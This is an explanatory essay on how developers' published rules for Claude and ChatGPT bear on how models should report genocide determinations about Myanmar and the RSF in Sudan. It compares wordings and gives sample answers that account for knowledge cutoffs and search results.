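Anthropic says that when Claude is asked for persuasive writing, it should present the best case that a position's defenders would make and end with opposing perspectives or factual disputes. Claude may refuse for "very extreme positions", such as endangering children or targeted political violence. These examples leave it unclear how Claude should respond to a request like the one Grok accepted, to rewrite a summary of Srebrenica as a scholarly debate.

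A developer can also put a new fact into the prompt. Anthropic did this for the US export controls that led it to suspend two Claude models in June 2026. The Opus 5 prompt describes the suspension, states that it happened after the training data ended, and tells Claude to confirm it if asked. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, which had a later cutoff.

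The developer could tell Claude about the ICJ's ruling in the same way, by adding one sentence to the prompt. This would be worth doing for a decision that important, but a prompt cannot hold every new finding by every court and UN mission. The developer would also have to keep the sentence up to date.

Willison notes that the published prompts leave out some of Claude's instructions, including the descriptions of its tools. In another post, he reports that Claude described its guidelines on web search and citation as coming in separate, unpublished blocks. A model's description of its instructions is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with the omissions Willison found. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check when Anthropic tells Claude to search, or which sources it tells Claude to prefer on genocide.

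Anthropic sets out broader principles for the model's values and behaviour in Claude's constitution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported the release of a new version on 21 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, the constitution calls for equal depth and rigour in treating different political viewpoints. That principle suits a debate about whether governments should sanction Myanmar. It would be a mistake to apply it to the ICJ's ruling and Myanmar's rejection of it, because only the ruling has legal force.

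OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced the early 2025 version, which includes a section called "Seek the truth together". According to OpenAI's summary of that section, models should be objective by default and clarify uncertain details. An answer that names the body that made a determination and gives its date fits both aims, but neither covers what a model should do when a government and a think tank use different labels.

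The Model Spec is clearer about genocide in general. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* reports that under the early 2025 version, ChatGPT would still tell users that genocide is wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its 27 October version, lists genocide among the harms that OpenAI's models must never facilitate. Neither rule settles whether a model should call the violence in El Fasher genocide.

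OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to new verdicts. A true report of the November ruling is an unsupported premise for a model whose training ended in June, because nothing it learned in training confirms the report. The model has to treat that report differently from a false claim, such as the claim that the court cleared Myanmar in 2022.

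These documents set out how the developers intend their models to behave, but neither company claims that its models always comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published on 25 March, describes the Model Spec as a target. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* says that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Only tests can show how often the models follow the documents.

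### Reporting a ruling that divided the judges

The ICJ's decision on Myanmar is final and binds the parties, yet six of the fifteen judges did not think the evidence proved genocidal intent. An answer can include both facts without giving them the same legal weight. These wordings show how easily the balance shifts:

| Wording | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|
| "Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya." | The matter is settled, but it is unclear who settled it |
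| "The ICJ ruled on 19 November 2026, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya." | A court decided, and some judges disagreed |
| "Judges disagree about whether Myanmar committed genocide." | There is no decision yet |
| "The ICJ ruled that Myanmar committed genocide, but Myanmar and six judges reject this." | The judges shared Myanmar's position |

The second wording is the best default. The first is defensible after a final judgment, just as newspapers call someone a murderer after a conviction, but it gives the reader nothing to check. The third is true of the judges as individuals but omits what they decided as a court. The fourth groups the dissenting judges with the state that lost, although those judges had no doubt that its forces had committed serious human rights violations.

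If the answer mentions the dissent, it should explain that the six judges thought forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the evidence. Saying only that "six judges found no genocide" could suggest that they doubted the killings. A user who wants to assess the dispute should start with the judgment's 25 paragraphs on whether other explanations fit Myanmar's conduct.

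The amount of detail should depend on the question. One sentence with the vote is enough if someone asks what the court decided, but an answer about whether the court was right needs the dissent and the criticism from legal scholars. The vote cited must also match the claim, because the judges voted separately on each claim.

### Two answers about the RSF

Suppose a user asks on 1 December 2026, "Is the RSF committing genocide?" A model without search, whose knowledge ends in June 2026, could answer:

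> The US government determined on 7 January 2025 that members of the RSF and allied militias had committed genocide in Sudan. In February 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the RSF had acted with genocidal intent in El Fasher, and described "hallmarks of genocide" there. I know of no court ruling on the question up to the end of June 2026, when my information ends. A search could find newer decisions.

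Each part has a purpose:

| Clause | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "The US government determined" | Names the body, so the user knows this is one government's position |
| "on 7 January 2025" | Keeps the sentence true if the US later changes its position |
| "members of the RSF and allied militias had committed genocide" | Gives the label and the people it covers |
| "a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the RSF had acted with genocidal intent in El Fasher" | Gives the mission's strongest finding and limits it to one city |
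| "hallmarks of genocide" | Keeps the mission's cautious label next to its finding on intent |
| "I know of no court ruling on the question up to the end of June 2026" | Shows what was undecided, with a date |
| "I can't tell you what has happened since" | States the limit of the model's knowledge about both new verdicts and new attacks |

An older model, with a cutoff in September 2024, should say that the United States found war crimes, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing in Sudan in December 2023, but had not determined that genocide occurred as of the model's cutoff. It should add that this may have changed.

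With search, the model could answer:

> The US government determined on 7 January 2025 that the RSF had committed genocide. UN investigators have come very close to the same conclusion, but no court has ruled on the question. In February 2026 the UN mission for Sudan found that the RSF had acted with genocidal intent against the Zaghawa and Fur in El Fasher. In July it reported further evidence and warned of similar tactics around El Obeid. The government aligned with the RSF rejects the UN findings. I searched on 1 December 2026 and found no newer verdict. These conclusions are about past attacks, so they do not settle whether the RSF is committing genocide now.

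The opening sentence answers the question as directly as the evidence allows. The phrase "come very close" needs the most care, because the mission's own wording supports more than "the UN found signs of genocide" but less than "the UN found genocide." The third sentence gives the finding itself so that the user can judge whether the summary is fair.

The dates let readers tell the two bodies' conclusions apart, and the phrase "further evidence" keeps them from mistaking the July report for a change of label. The answer presents the denial only as the position of the RSF-aligned government. The model should link to the State Department's statement and the mission's reports because news headlines about them vary so much.

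"My search found no newer verdict" is safer than "there is no newer verdict", because the search may have missed one. The last sentence is there because the user asked what the RSF is doing now, while the US government and the UN mission reached conclusions about what it had already done. The warning about El Obeid is a reason for concern about the present, but the mission has not said it found genocidal intent there.
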